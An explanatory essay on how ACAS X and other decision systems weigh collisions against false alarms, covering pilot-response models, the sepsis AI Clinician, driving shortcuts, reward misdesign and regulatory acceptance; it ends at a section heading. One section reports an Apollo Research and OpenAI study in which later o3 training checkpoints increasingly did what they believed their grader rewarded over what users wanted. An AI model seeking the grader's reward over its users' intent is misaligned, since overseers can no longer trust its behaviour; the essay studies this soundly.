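ACAS X handles uncertainty about when pilots will respond less pessimistically, by giving each possible delay a probability. In 2011, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer measured how much this helps. They computed one version of the logic for a pilot who always responds to the initial advice after exactly five seconds and to a change of advice after three. They computed two others for pilots with random delays, one who drops the old advice as soon as it changes and one who keeps following it until starting on the new advice. They then tested each version, and TCAS, with all three kinds of pilot in half a million simulated encounters.

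| Logic | Near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters: fixed delay | Random delay, drops old advice | Random delay, keeps to old advice | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computed for fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Computed for random delay, drops old advice | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Computed for random delay, keeps to old advice | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
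| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The logic computed for a fixed delay had 142 percent more near mid-air collisions when pilots responded at random and dropped the old advice. The logic computed for those pilots did almost as well as the fixed-delay logic when the delay was fixed, and much better in other cases. It issued about 12 percent more alerts, but the added safety justifies them. All three versions also outperformed TCAS with every kind of pilot, so a model can be wrong about pilots and still produce better advice than the rules it replaces.

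In all of these simulations, though, the pilot eventually responds to advice that stays in force. Real pilots may do the opposite of what the system advises. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. An air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

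Once the Tupolev was descending, the cargo aircraft needed advice to climb. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) explains that TCAS II version 7.0 often failed to reverse its advice when both aircraft were climbing or both were descending. Version 7.1 added a feature that monitors whether the pilot is complying and reverses the advice in time.

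The 2011 logic gets the same ability from its belief state, without a special rule. Each second, it compares the aircraft's vertical speed with what a complying pilot would produce and updates the probability that the pilot is following the advice. This takes time, and in one simulated encounter the probability did not reach 0.95 until ten seconds after the pilot began to respond.

### A model estimated from hospital records

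Collision avoidance can rely on the well-known physics of a climbing aircraft, but the AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis, had no such knowledge to build on. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and doses of the two treatments into 25 combinations. Using hospital records divided into four-hour steps, they counted how often each state followed another after each dose combination. They then set a reward of 100 for survival and a penalty of 100 for death, and solved the resulting Markov decision process (MDP).

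On average, the computed policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended had the lowest death rate. Komorowski and colleagues took this as support for the policy, but another possible explanation is that doctors depart furthest from standard doses for the patients who are doing worst.

An invented example shows how such records can mislead a solver. A hundred patients look the same in the records, but fifty are in fact much sicker, which the doctors can see at the bedside. A drug lowers the death rate from 60 to 40 percent among the sicker patients and from 10 to 5 percent among the others. The doctors give it to all of the sicker patients and none of the others. The records then contain a death rate of 40 percent with the drug and 10 percent without it, so the solved policy withholds the drug from everyone:

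| Policy | Deaths among 100 patients |
|---|---:|
| Give the drug to everyone | 22.5 |
| The doctors' own choices | 25 |
| Copy the doctors' rate: treat half, at random | 28.75 |
| Solve the model estimated from the records | 35 |

The copy does worse than the doctors because it lacks information they had. The solver does worse still because it picks the action the model rates highest, and here that rating is wrong. An optimiser tends to exploit errors in its model that make an action look better than it is.

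The AI Clinician used dozens of measurements per patient, so it probably missed less than this example does. But in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman and colleagues ask of any such system whether it had all the information that the doctors acted on. They also ask how many patients the evaluation actually rests on. If a new policy agrees with the doctors on half of all decisions, it agrees on ten in a row for about one patient in 1,000. Records of 10,000 patients would then contain only about ten whom doctors treated as the policy would have. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this mismatch by splitting the error into two parts, one from the model's mistakes on the recorded data and one from the difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data.

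Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments that the original paper's policy recommended for individual patients and doubted that they were optimal. Such doubts are reasonable because the model uses four-hour steps, so it cannot represent a patient's blood pressure collapsing within minutes.

The AI Clinician uses an explicit model, with written rewards and a table of transition probabilities that anyone can inspect. But someone who did not already suspect that a variable was missing would not have discovered this by inspecting the model.

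### Shortcuts in recorded driving

Learned driving policies have the opposite problem. They receive far more information than they need and may come to rely on false associations, which developers call shortcuts. Guo and colleagues looked for such associations in SparseDrive. Look's list of shortcuts from earlier research includes repeating the driver's previous action and relying on the car's own speed and motion instead of the camera images.

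*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes driving policies that would stop, for example at a red light, and then fail to start again. In the recordings used to train them, a stationary car was nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the policies learned to treat low speed as a signal not to accelerate.

Ordinary training scores don't catch this. A car that waits 30 seconds at a light, recorded ten times a second, gives 300 examples, and in 299 of them the right action is to stay put. A policy that always stays put is wrong in only one example out of 300, but it never crosses the junction. Its one error leaves it in the same state, where it makes the same error again. Ross and Bagnell's bound allows for this spread of errors.

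The shortcut works as long as the pattern in the recordings also holds on the road. It fails under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it operates in. Here the policy itself causes the shift by sitting through a green light. Human drivers do not do this, so the recordings hardly cover it.

ACAS X can't learn to depend on a building or on a pilot's last action, because its designers give it only a handful of variables. For the same reason, it can't detect that an intruder is lining up with a runway. Choosing the variables by hand risks omitting important information like this, but a system trained on everything may use information that is irrelevant.

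### Testing a system on its own assumptions

Suppose engineers test the alert policy in a simulator that also assumes conflicts persist with probability 0.1. A million simulated encounters will give an expected penalty for waiting very close to 1.1, but if the true probability is 0.2, that figure is too low by half. The test can reveal arithmetic errors but not an error in the assumed probability, because the simulator and the policy use the same one.

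For this reason, ACAS X's developers tested it on the more detailed encounter models fitted to radar recordings, which removes much of the circularity but not all of it. The developers adjusted the penalties over many rounds until the results on their encounters were good, so those encounters are no longer an independent test. The encounter models also make their own assumptions, such as how many aircraft there are and how often they may change course.

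Learned policies have the same problem when developers train a simulator on the recordings they used for the policy. If no recording contains a child on a sledge, the policy was not trained on one and the simulator will probably never produce one.

### ACAS Xa in European traffic

European traffic provided a partly independent test of ACAS Xa, because American engineers had tuned the system on American traffic. SESAR's *ACAS Xa European acceptability framework*, a 2019 summary from the European Union's air traffic research programme, reports that an earlier version was 16 percent safer than TCAS II in simulated European traffic. It also lists several concerns, including twice as many very close encounters without an instruction to change course and more sequences of several advisories in a row. SESAR concluded that ACAS Xa's benefits depended more than TCAS II's on pilots following advisories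 faithfully.

EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, then tested a revised version. It collected more than 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries and fitted a new encounter model to them. The recordings included pilots' responses to TCAS II, so the team removed these where it could to avoid testing the new system on encounters that the old one had partly resolved. The team ran about 140 million simulations, which took three months of computing.

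| Measure | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk ratio, all encounters | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores the advice | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
| Resolution advisories in the recorded encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close recorded encounters without a corrective advisory, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |

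The lower figure in each EUROCONTROL range is for intruders that broadcast their satellite position. The overall gain of 16 to 24 percent is consistent with the 20 percent that ICAO reports.

In the second row, the advantage of ACAS Xa grew to 47 percent when one pilot ignored the advice, which goes against SESAR's concern about the system's dependence on pilots. EUROCONTROL's result is better evidence because it comes from simulating a pilot who ignored the advice, though on a later version of the system. SESAR had inferred the dependence from the kinds of advisories the system gave.

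The third row shows a weakness in ACAS Xa, which EUROCONTROL traced to vertical chases, in which the system sometimes tells a pilot to level off on the far side of the intruder's altitude. The loss is at most 0.1 percentage points, while the gain when one pilot ignores the advice is 1.8 points. EUROCONTROL therefore calculates that ACAS Xa performs better overall at these altitudes if more than one pilot in 18 fails to comply, and studies of actual flights suggest that more do. SESAR's earlier *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* also found that pilots' responses often differed from those assumed in TCAS II's design.

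Most of these simulations used the international standard pilot response for such tests, which is also the response TCAS II assumes when it projects a climb or descent. If this favours either system, it probably favours TCAS II.

EUROCONTROL could also check its encounter model against recorded encounters, and the results did not always match. ACAS Xa reduced the number of aircraft that strayed more than 300 feet from their path by 24 percent in the generated encounters but increased it by 39 percent in the recorded ones. EUROCONTROL preferred the recordings and told readers not to trust the model's figures for even larger deviations, although these were statistically significant. Significance tests account for chance variation in the sample, but they do not detect whether the model generates the wrong encounters.

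Recordings cannot replace the encounter model for measuring safety, because even 12 million flight hours contain too few dangerous encounters. The risk ratios therefore still depend on traffic generated by the model, and encounter models have missed important cases before. EUROCONTROL says that the previous European model, built from data collected up to 2006, did not adequately cover encounters like the Überlingen collision, so analysts had to build a separate model for them. The new model's structure comes from the American one, so it may miss some of the same cases. It also covers only encounters between two aircraft, and EUROCONTROL relied on American tests for encounters with more.

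Air traffic also keeps changing. Controllers at Maastricht, who manage the upper airspace over four countries, told EUROCONTROL that airliners fly higher than they used to and that some descend more slowly. The number of navigation points in their system grew from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in the ten years before the report.

### Leaving the simulator

Flight tests expose a system to behaviour that its designers did not specify. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters during development, which revealed several performance problems. The team used the data to correct its simulation tools. The system then flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. That evaluation led to changes in the warnings that come before a resolution advisory and in the software that tracks other aircraft.

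A test programme can measure the inputs to a calculation of collision risk, such as how soon pilots respond and how far off the sensors are. It can't measure the risk itself, because jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours and the tests will almost certainly include none.

Monitoring in service works the same way on a larger scale. Whenever TCAS II or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it also broadcasts a report, which authorities collect and compare with radar tracks. In the alert example, 300 real encounters would contain about 30 persisting conflicts if the model's probability of 0.1 were right and about 60 if the true probability were 0.2. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The expected number of collisions over the same encounters would be 0.6 or 1.2, a difference too small to detect. Checking an intermediate prediction,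 such as how often conflicts persist, can therefore expose a wrong model long before the accident record does.

EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa for as long as it is in use, partly because the testing was uneven. The part that chooses advisories was tested in simulations equivalent to billions of flight hours, but the part that tracks other aircraft was tested on only tens of thousands of hours of data, often from flight trials. TCAS II was also carefully validated, but two faults in its tracking equipment became apparent only after installation. Finding and correcting them took more than a year.

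## Who decides what a collision or a false alarm costs?

Engineers can discover through monitoring that a probability in their model is wrong, but not that a penalty is wrong, because a penalty represents how much people want to avoid an outcome. In the two-moment alert example, a collision counted as much as 500 alerts, and that penalty helped determine what the system did.

In 1,000 conflicts like the one in the example, a system that alerts at the first moment issues 1,000 alerts, and on average one collision still happens. A system that waits issues about 100 alerts, and on average two collisions happen. Waiting therefore prevents about 900 alerts but leads to one more collision. The calculation favours waiting if a collision counts as less than 900 alerts, and alerting at once if it counts as more. A designer who wrote 1,000 instead of 500 would get the opposite policy from the same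 probabilities.

The optimiser cannot determine whether to use 500 or 1,000. It finds the policy with the lowest penalty for whichever number is supplied. Choosing the number is a judgement about how much disturbance to accept for a small reduction in the chance of many deaths.

Designers who care only about safety still have to decide how heavily to penalize alerts. Michael Castle, the engineer whose interim results for ACAS X appeared earlier, told an audience that his team could design a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. In practice it would not stay safe, because pilots would stop listening. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, notes that TCAS alerts so often near closely spaced parallel runways that pilots often switch off its resolution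 advisories during the approach. Part of the penalty for an alert therefore accounts for a loss of safety that the model otherwise leaves out.

Published versions of the ACAS X logic weigh collisions against alerts differently. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's 2011 version treated a near mid-air collision as being as bad as 100 alerts, and Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2013 version treated it as being as bad as 400. A difference of that size can reverse a design decision. In the 2011 simulations of pilots who respond after random delays and drop old advice, the logic computed for such pilots issued about 1,400 more alerts per 100,000 encounters than the fixed-delay logic and prevented about 7 more near mid-air collisions. That is roughly 200 extra alerts for each near mid-air collision prevented, which is worthwhile under the 2013 weighting but not under the 2011 one.

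### Fifteen months of adjustment

Neither penalty came from measuring harm. Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one near mid-air collision in ten is an actual collision. If one near mid-air collision is penalized as much as 400 alerts, an actual collision would be about as bad as 4,000 alerts, or somewhat more. This is hard to defend as a judgment about the deaths of everyone on two aircraft. The penalties make more sense as settings that engineers adjust until the system behaves acceptably in simulation.

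Holland and colleagues adjusted the penalties for collisions and false alarms over 15 months, computing nine versions of the logic and comparing each with TCAS II. To measure safety, they generated millions of encounters from the American encounter model. To measure disturbance, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had alerted, recorded around 21 busy terminal areas. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and used a flight simulator to judge whether the timing of alerts would suit pilots.

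After each round, the team listed what was acceptable and deficient, ranked the changes they wanted, and looked for penalties that would produce them. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The final version issued about two thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

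Like the infinite online costs, this penalty is a prohibition, not a measure of harm. It applies even when a second reversal is the only way to avoid a collision.

Sometimes no existing penalty produced the behaviour the team wanted. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS overall but issued more instructions to climb or descend. The team added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. Later versions replaced many of these instructions with milder advice, such as levelling off.

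The team required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. This avoided some arguments about values, because nobody had to accept a worse result on one measure to get a better one on another. It also made TCAS the standard for what was tolerable. The rule was not absolute. The final version of ACAS X strengthened its advice 6 percent more often than TCAS did. The team attributed this to ACAS X starting with the least disruptive advice and strengthening it only if necessary.

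Local complaints also influenced the penalties. Planned 500-foot separations caused many of the American alerts, so the team worked on those encounters and cut alerts in them by 67 percent. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that this reduction matters in the United States but not in other countries, where pilots rarely fly such procedures.

### Asking people to choose between designs

Every change to the penalties required a new table and new simulations. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, reports that testing one set of penalties took about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes. A search that tried 5,000 sets would take about 70 days.

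To reduce the number of trials, the developers used a surrogate model, a statistical estimate of how the system would perform with untested penalties. A computer fits the surrogate to the results so far and uses it to pick the next set of penalties to simulate, favouring sets that look promising or that little is known about. It then adds the new result and refits the surrogate.

The surrogate saves computing time, but it needs a single score to optimise. The developers measured twelve aspects of safety and disturbance, so somebody had to decide how much each counted towards that score. Choosing these weights required the same value judgement that the penalties were supposed to settle.

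People are poor at stating such weights and better at choosing between two concrete designs. In the alert example, an engineer could ask an expert to choose between a design that produces 1,000 alerts and one collision and a design that produces 100 alerts and two collisions. An expert who prefers the second considers one collision less bad than 900 alerts. If the expert also prefers 400 alerts and one collision to 100 alerts and two collisions, they consider a collision worse than 300 alerts. Inferring values from choices like these is called preference elicitation.

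Lepird's method does this for many weights at once. It treats each weight as uncertain, starts from the designers' guesses and updates them by Bayes' rule using the experts' choices. It also assumes that the weights an expert applies vary a little from one answer to the next, so it can handle contradictory answers.

In a small trial with two measures, the designers had guessed a weight of 0.99 for near mid-air collisions and 0.01 for alerts. With those weights, the search had concentrated on safety and neglected alerts. An expert's choices implied weights of 0.51 and 0.49, so the designers' guess was far from the balance the expert wanted. The nearly equal weights don't mean that the expert considered one alert as bad as one near mid-air collision, because the score first divides each measure by its own target.

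For the full system, the developers tuned the eight most important penalties for several weeks and then presented five of the best designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. Passengers were not on this list, except in so far as the FAA represents them. The consulted groups said that two measures were already better than expected and could get worse if necessary to improve two others. They also wanted an improvement in a twelfth measure. The inferred weights changed accordingly:

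| Measure | Designers' weight | Weight after consultation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 and 2 together (better than expected) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 and 4 together (to be improved) | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 12 (to be improved) | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After further tuning with the new weights, measures 3, 4 and 12 improved, and measures 1 and 2 stayed almost the same. Lepird cautions that further tuning would have brought some improvement even with the old weights, and there was no run with those weights for comparison.

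The measures in the table are numbered because Lepird withheld their names to avoid "putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". Measures 1 and 2 have values of about 26 and 2 per million, which are plausible rates of near mid-air collision. If that is what they are, the consultation halved the weight on safety. That may have been reasonable for a system already well ahead of TCAS, but an outsider cannot tell.

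### The altitude limit over the Potomac

Some trade-offs are made outside the optimiser. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The jet carried TCAS II, and the helicopter had no collision avoidance system. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the report by the NTSB, the US accident investigators, TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic alert 19 seconds before the collision. This alert, a spoken "Traffic, traffic", tells pilots to look for another aircraft but not to manoeuvre.

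TCAS gave no resolution advisory because it suppresses all of them near the ground. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) gives the limits as 1,100 feet above the ground for a climbing aircraft and 900 feet for a descending one. Wagner describes them as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts and concludes that TCAS worked as designed. Katz and colleagues report that trials with airline crews, held before TCAS was generally introduced, led the designers to raise the low-altitude limit.

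ACAS Xa kept the same limits. Below them, a rule applied after the logic table lookup blocks every advisory, so it makes no difference whether the table gives a collision the weight of 100 alerts or 400.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where much of ACAS X was developed, simulated the Washington encounter for the investigators. It ran each combination of equipment and limits at least 100 times with different sensor errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts and followed every resolution advisory after a five-second delay.

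| Equipment and limit | Result compared with TCAS II at its present limits |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet, present limits | Traffic alert 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| TCAS II on the jet, limit lowered to 300 feet | Risk of near mid-air collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, limit lowered to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| Draft ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS II on the jet at present limits | Risk more than 50% lower |

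Changing one number in the old rule-based system achieved most of the reduction. The optimised logic added to that reduction only when the same number was also changed. With the present limits, the optimised logic would have helped the jet's crew only by giving them eight more seconds to look for the helicopter.

These simulations measure the benefit of a lower limit in an encounter that ended in a collision, but not the extra alerts that crews would receive on ordinary landings. The NTSB notes that TCAS often issues advisories when pilots are keeping clear of each other by sight, because its logic does not account for the smaller distances involved. Controllers at this airport relied on that practice to separate helicopters from airliners, so a lower limit might produce many alerts there.

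An alert during landing can also do harm. Investigators had two airline crews fly the approach in a simulator and look for traffic for five seconds after an alert. When one captain looked back, he found the aircraft too high and abandoned the landing. ACAS X's weighting treats one near mid-air collision as equal to 400 alerts, so a lower altitude limit would be justified if it prevented at least one for every 400 additional advisories. But that weighting applies to alerts in general, and an advisory at 300 feet probably deserves a higher penalty than one at cruising altitude. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), would have the FAA study the question.

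### Costs that nobody writes down

A policy trained by imitation inherits the trade-offs of the people it copies. In the log of 1,000 encounters from the alert example, every crew waited. If those crews knew the true risks and chose sensibly, they considered a collision somewhere between 2 and 900 times as bad as an alert. The log can't narrow that range, because every value in it leads to the same behaviour. But the crews may instead have waited out of habit or because their airline discouraged early alerts.

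The developer therefore decides about values by choosing whose behaviour to copy. Tesla says its network imitates good human driving, which leaves open who counts as a good driver. A company that kept only recordings of its most cautious drivers would get a different balance between delay and danger from one that kept typical drivers. Neither company would have written down how much weight it gives to delay or danger. An outsider could try to infer those weights from how the car behaves, but would have to know the risks the car faced each time.

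### Rewards that approve of crashing

Reinforcement learning needs a written reward, which makes the trade-off visible again and lets outsiders find mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight simple checks for reward functions and applied them to published research on automated driving. They found flaws in nearly all the rewards they examined.

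One way to check a reward function is to calculate the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. In an invented example, a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 100 per crash, while a parked car earns nothing. The two score the same at one crash every 10 kilometres, so a car that crashes once every 11 kilometres scores higher than a parked one. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about one police-reported crash every 400,000 kilometres. For an average driver to score no higher than a parked car, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 4 million points.

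Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the published rewards. Even the most cautious reward function they could test would have given a favorable score to a driver who crashed far more often than their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. The researchers who wrote these functions presumably did not want such drivers. They had chosen a penalty that looked large next to the other numbers without working out what crash rate it implied.

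Another common fault is adding bonuses to help a policy learn faster, such as one for staying in the centre of the lane. Such a bonus can change which behaviour scores best, so that a car loses points for swerving around a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues also criticise adjusting a reward by trial and error until the trained policy looks right, because the adjusted reward may suit only one learning algorithm or test environment. ACAS X's developers adjusted their penalties in much the same way, but they judged the results by near mid-air collisions and alerts, not by the penalties themselves.

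### When the same rewards give different policies

Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) tried this kind of tuning on a learned policy in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*. They trained neural networks to do the job of ACAS Xu, the version for large drones. Each network could combine a climb or descent with a left or right turn, whereas ACAS Xu has separate tables for vertical and horizontal advice. The reward function gave a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision and smaller penalties for alerting, reversing an alert and ending an alert.

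The team used Lepird's surrogate software to tune the three smaller penalties, with the performance of ACAS Xu as the target. In the score that guided the search, they gave near mid-air collisions a weight of only 0.05 and alerts a weight of 0.80. Many networks had learned to avoid collisions by alerting in nearly every encounter, and the team chose these weights to steer the search away from such networks, not because they cared more about alerts.

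| System | Near mid-air collisions | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network, original penalties | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Network, tuned penalties | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

The percentages are shares of simulated encounters, half of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without any system. Tuning cut the network's near mid-air collisions by 61 percent, but it still had more than twice as many as ACAS Xu and did slightly worse on both other measures. The comparison probably overstates the network's performance, because the team tested it on the same encounters they had used for tuning.

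More importantly, the penalties did not fully determine how the trained networks behaved. For each set of penalties, the team trained three networks that differed only in their random starting values and the random order of their training examples. With one set, the three networks alerted in 19, 32 and 92 percent of encounters. With another, one network alerted in 42 percent of encounters and the other two in almost 100 percent. Dynamic programming, by contrast, produces the same table every time from the same model and penalties.

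The penalties the team finally chose gave more stable results, ranging from 19 to 27 percent. The two unstable sets had by far the lowest penalties for alerting among the five best sets, so a network that alerted constantly may have been penalized too little to learn to alert less often.

Cone and colleagues also suspect that the mix of training encounters made the networks overcautious. About 40 percent of the encounters would have ended in a near mid-air collision if the drone had done nothing, far more than in real traffic. Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it calculates the best action separately for each state, however often that state occurs. In a network, the situations that dominate training can affect behaviour in all the others.

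### Treating the written cost as evidence

A system may not do what its designer wants for two reasons. The specified costs may not reflect the designer's priorities, and a learned policy may not minimise those costs. An optimiser such as the one behind ACAS X largely removes the second problem, apart from the approximations in the table, but it can make the first worse by applying a badly chosen cost exactly.

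Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a remedy for the first problem in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and not as the final word. Designers usually choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. It therefore says little about situations they did not consider. In costs instead of rewards, the inference is:

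P(true costs | written costs) ∝ P(written costs | true costs) × P(true costs)

The first factor on the right is large when the policy derived from the written costs would also do well under the true costs in the designer's own test situations.

In the alert example, a designer tests a penalty of 500 for a collision in traffic where conflicts persist with probability 0.1, and is satisfied with the result. Any penalty between 2 and 900 would have produced the same behaviour, so the test gives no reason to prefer 500 to 200 or 800. Then traffic becomes denser and the probability rises to 0.2. The system should now wait if the penalty is below 267 and alert at once if it is above. A literal optimiser uses 500 and alerts. A system using inverse reward design considers the whole range and, if it plans cautiously, compares the worst cases. At a penalty of 900, the loss is 3.8 for waiting and 1.9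 for alerting, so it also alerts. If the designer had written 200, the literal optimiser would wait, while the cautious system would still alert.

In the paper's main example, a designer writes rewards for a robot that crosses grass and dirt paths, and forgets that other places have lava. A robot that optimises the written reward may drive through lava because the reward doesn't penalise it. A robot using inverse reward design infers that the reward carries no information about lava and goes around it. The experiments used small grid worlds. On a real road, a car that treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous would stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags, so the method still needs another source of information about which unfamiliar things are dangerous.

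### Learning to please the grader

Inverse reward design does not help if training produces a policy that pursues a different goal. A policy that learns by trial and error keeps whatever behaviour raises its score. During training, doing what the designer wants and doing what the scoring program rewards may lead to the same actions, and so to the same score. The actions differ only later, in situations where the two goals conflict.

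Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested language models for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader, the program that assigns scores in training, rewarded one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had learned the grader rewarded.

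This is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to seek the reward itself, beyond any particular behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. It comes from one training run, and the researchers deliberately created the conflict between grader and users. It also does not transfer directly to a network like the one Cone and colleagues trained, which has 25 numerical inputs and cannot represent who scores it. The concern applies to general models that can represent how people evaluate them. An outsider could not tell what such a model pursues by reading its published reward function.

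### Is a written cost an accountable one?

The case for explicit costs is that people can find, dispute and change them. When Holland and colleagues saw too many reversals, they raised one penalty and measured the effect. Investigators of the Washington collision could change one altitude limit without changing anything else.

A sceptic can object that publishing a penalty doesn't make it easy to scrutinise when it is one of many. Lepird's description of ACAS X mentions dozens of penalties, and their effects interact so strongly that engineers need large simulations to find out what a change will do. A pilot who read the full list would learn little about how often the system will interrupt a normal landing. Some of the most consequential choices, such as the altitude limits, are not in the table of penalties.

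The sceptic is right that a list of penalties informs the public poorly. It would be more useful to publish the rates of near mid-air collisions, alerts and reversals for several possible designs, so that people could see what each improvement makes worse. The developers of ACAS X showed such figures to regulators, manufacturers and pilots, but the published version left out the names. Developers of a learned system could publish the same kind of comparison without writing down any penalties, so this part of accountability depends more on disclosure than on how the policy was made.

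Explicit penalties have a clearer advantage once people object to the balance between collisions and false alarms, because the recomputed table is the best policy for the new penalties under the model. Cone and colleagues had to train three networks for each new set of penalties and keep the best one.

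## What have aviation regulators accepted?

Engineers can recompute the ACAS X table for new penalties, but airlines cannot use the new table until aviation authorities accept it. In 2010, when Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed computing the logic, it was unclear whether any authority would certify millions of numbers that nobody had written by hand. Authorities in the United States and Europe have since accepted a computed table for airliners, but as of January 2026, no airliner was using it.

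### From standard to permission

RTCA, a US body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, began work on a standard for ACAS Xa in 2013. Rosenkrans reported in 2014 that the FAA expected final approval in 2018. RTCA published the standard as DO-385 in October 2018, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published it as ED-256.

The FAA adopted the standard in an order called TSO-C219, which took effect on 28 February 2020. Such an order sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment, and each manufacturer must apply for approval of its own product. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation to industry, notes that US operating rules already accepted systems equivalent to TCAS II. American airlines could therefore have installed ACAS Xa as soon as a manufacturer had an approved unit to sell.

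ICAO was the next to accept ACAS Xa. It asked its member states for comments in April 2020, and most of the 51 states and six international organisations that replied were supportive. Its Amendment 91, which has applied since 3 November 2022, allows ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS II 7.1.

The amendment had to deal with TCAS II rules that have no counterpart in a table of expected costs. For example, the list of nominal warning times from 15 to 35 seconds now applies only to TCAS II. ACAS X has no fixed warning time for a resolution advisory, because the time depends on the costs in the table. ICAO requires only that the preceding traffic alert come early enough for the crew to prepare. Other limits apply to both systems. Neither may respond to inadequate predicted separation by reversing its advice more than once per intruder, and neither may issue resolution advisories below about 1,000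 feet. These limits resemble the prohibitions that ACAS X's designers added by hand, and a regulator can check them without knowing anything about the table.

Europe took longer to accept ACAS Xa. EU law required large aircraft to carry version 7.1 of the TCAS II logic, so an airliner with only ACAS Xa could not legally fly there. RTCA's *SC147 WG75 2022 11 15 Minutes* (2023) record that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked in September 2022 for a corrected edition of the standard as quickly as possible, so that the planned European rules could cite a "clean" text. By then the standards bodies had issued one set of changes, and the FAA had listed corrections in an appendix to its order. The corrected edition came out in June 2023. According to EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023), it also includes changes that engineers proposed while building early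 versions and developing other members of the ACAS X family.

EASA opened its proposal to public comment in May 2023 in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023). The European Commission then made it law in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025), which took effect on 10 March 2025. The regulation requires turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off, or may carry more than 19 passengers, to have either TCAS II 7.1 or ACAS Xa. Airlines that already have TCAS II do not need to do anything. FlightGlobal called the regulation the first major change to these European rules since the 2015 requirement for version 7.1.

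The permission covers only one member of the ACAS X family, ACAS Xa. EASA (2024) stated in its draft to the Commission that this was the only variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS II 7.1 in European airspace. The regulation excludes drones, so it does not address ACAS Xu. The FAA has updated its standards for the equipment drones use to detect other aircraft. Unmanned Airspace reports that the updates, effective in February 2026, include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu.

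Almost five years passed between the first edition of the ACAS X standard and the corrected one, and adoption into European law took nearly two more. Supporters had expected ACAS X to be easier to update than TCAS II, whose last revision took nearly six years. The calculation is certainly faster, but much of the time for ACAS X went on consultation and legal drafting, which would take as long for a new table as for a new rule.

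### What a manufacturer has to show

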